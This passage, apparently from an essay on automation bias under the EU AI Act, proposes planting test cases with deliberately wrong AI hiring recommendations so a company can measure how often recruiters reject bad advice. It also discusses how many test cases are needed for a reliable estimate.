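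Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator can't easily prove that a recruiter lacked it. A recruiter can also be aware of automation bias and still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* accepts that the real aim is to reduce the bias. Measuring how often people reject wrong advice would therefore make more sense than testing whether they are aware of the bias.

A company could do this by planting test cases among the real ones. Airports already do something similar with software that occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag to see whether the screener notices. A hiring company could plant invented applications in which the system's recommendation rests on a clear mistake, such as a misread job title. It would also need to plant cases in which the recommendation is correct, because a recruiter who rejected every recommendation would catch every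 error.

The company would need a fair number of test cases. If a recruiter caught 8 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. With 40 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 30% to 50%, so it would be better to combine the results of several recruiters. Planted cases would show whether she reads the files and acts on what she finds, but not whether she would notice a subtle bias or correctly predict how well someone would do the job. The company could also test whether its own explanations help by showing them in a random half of the cases.
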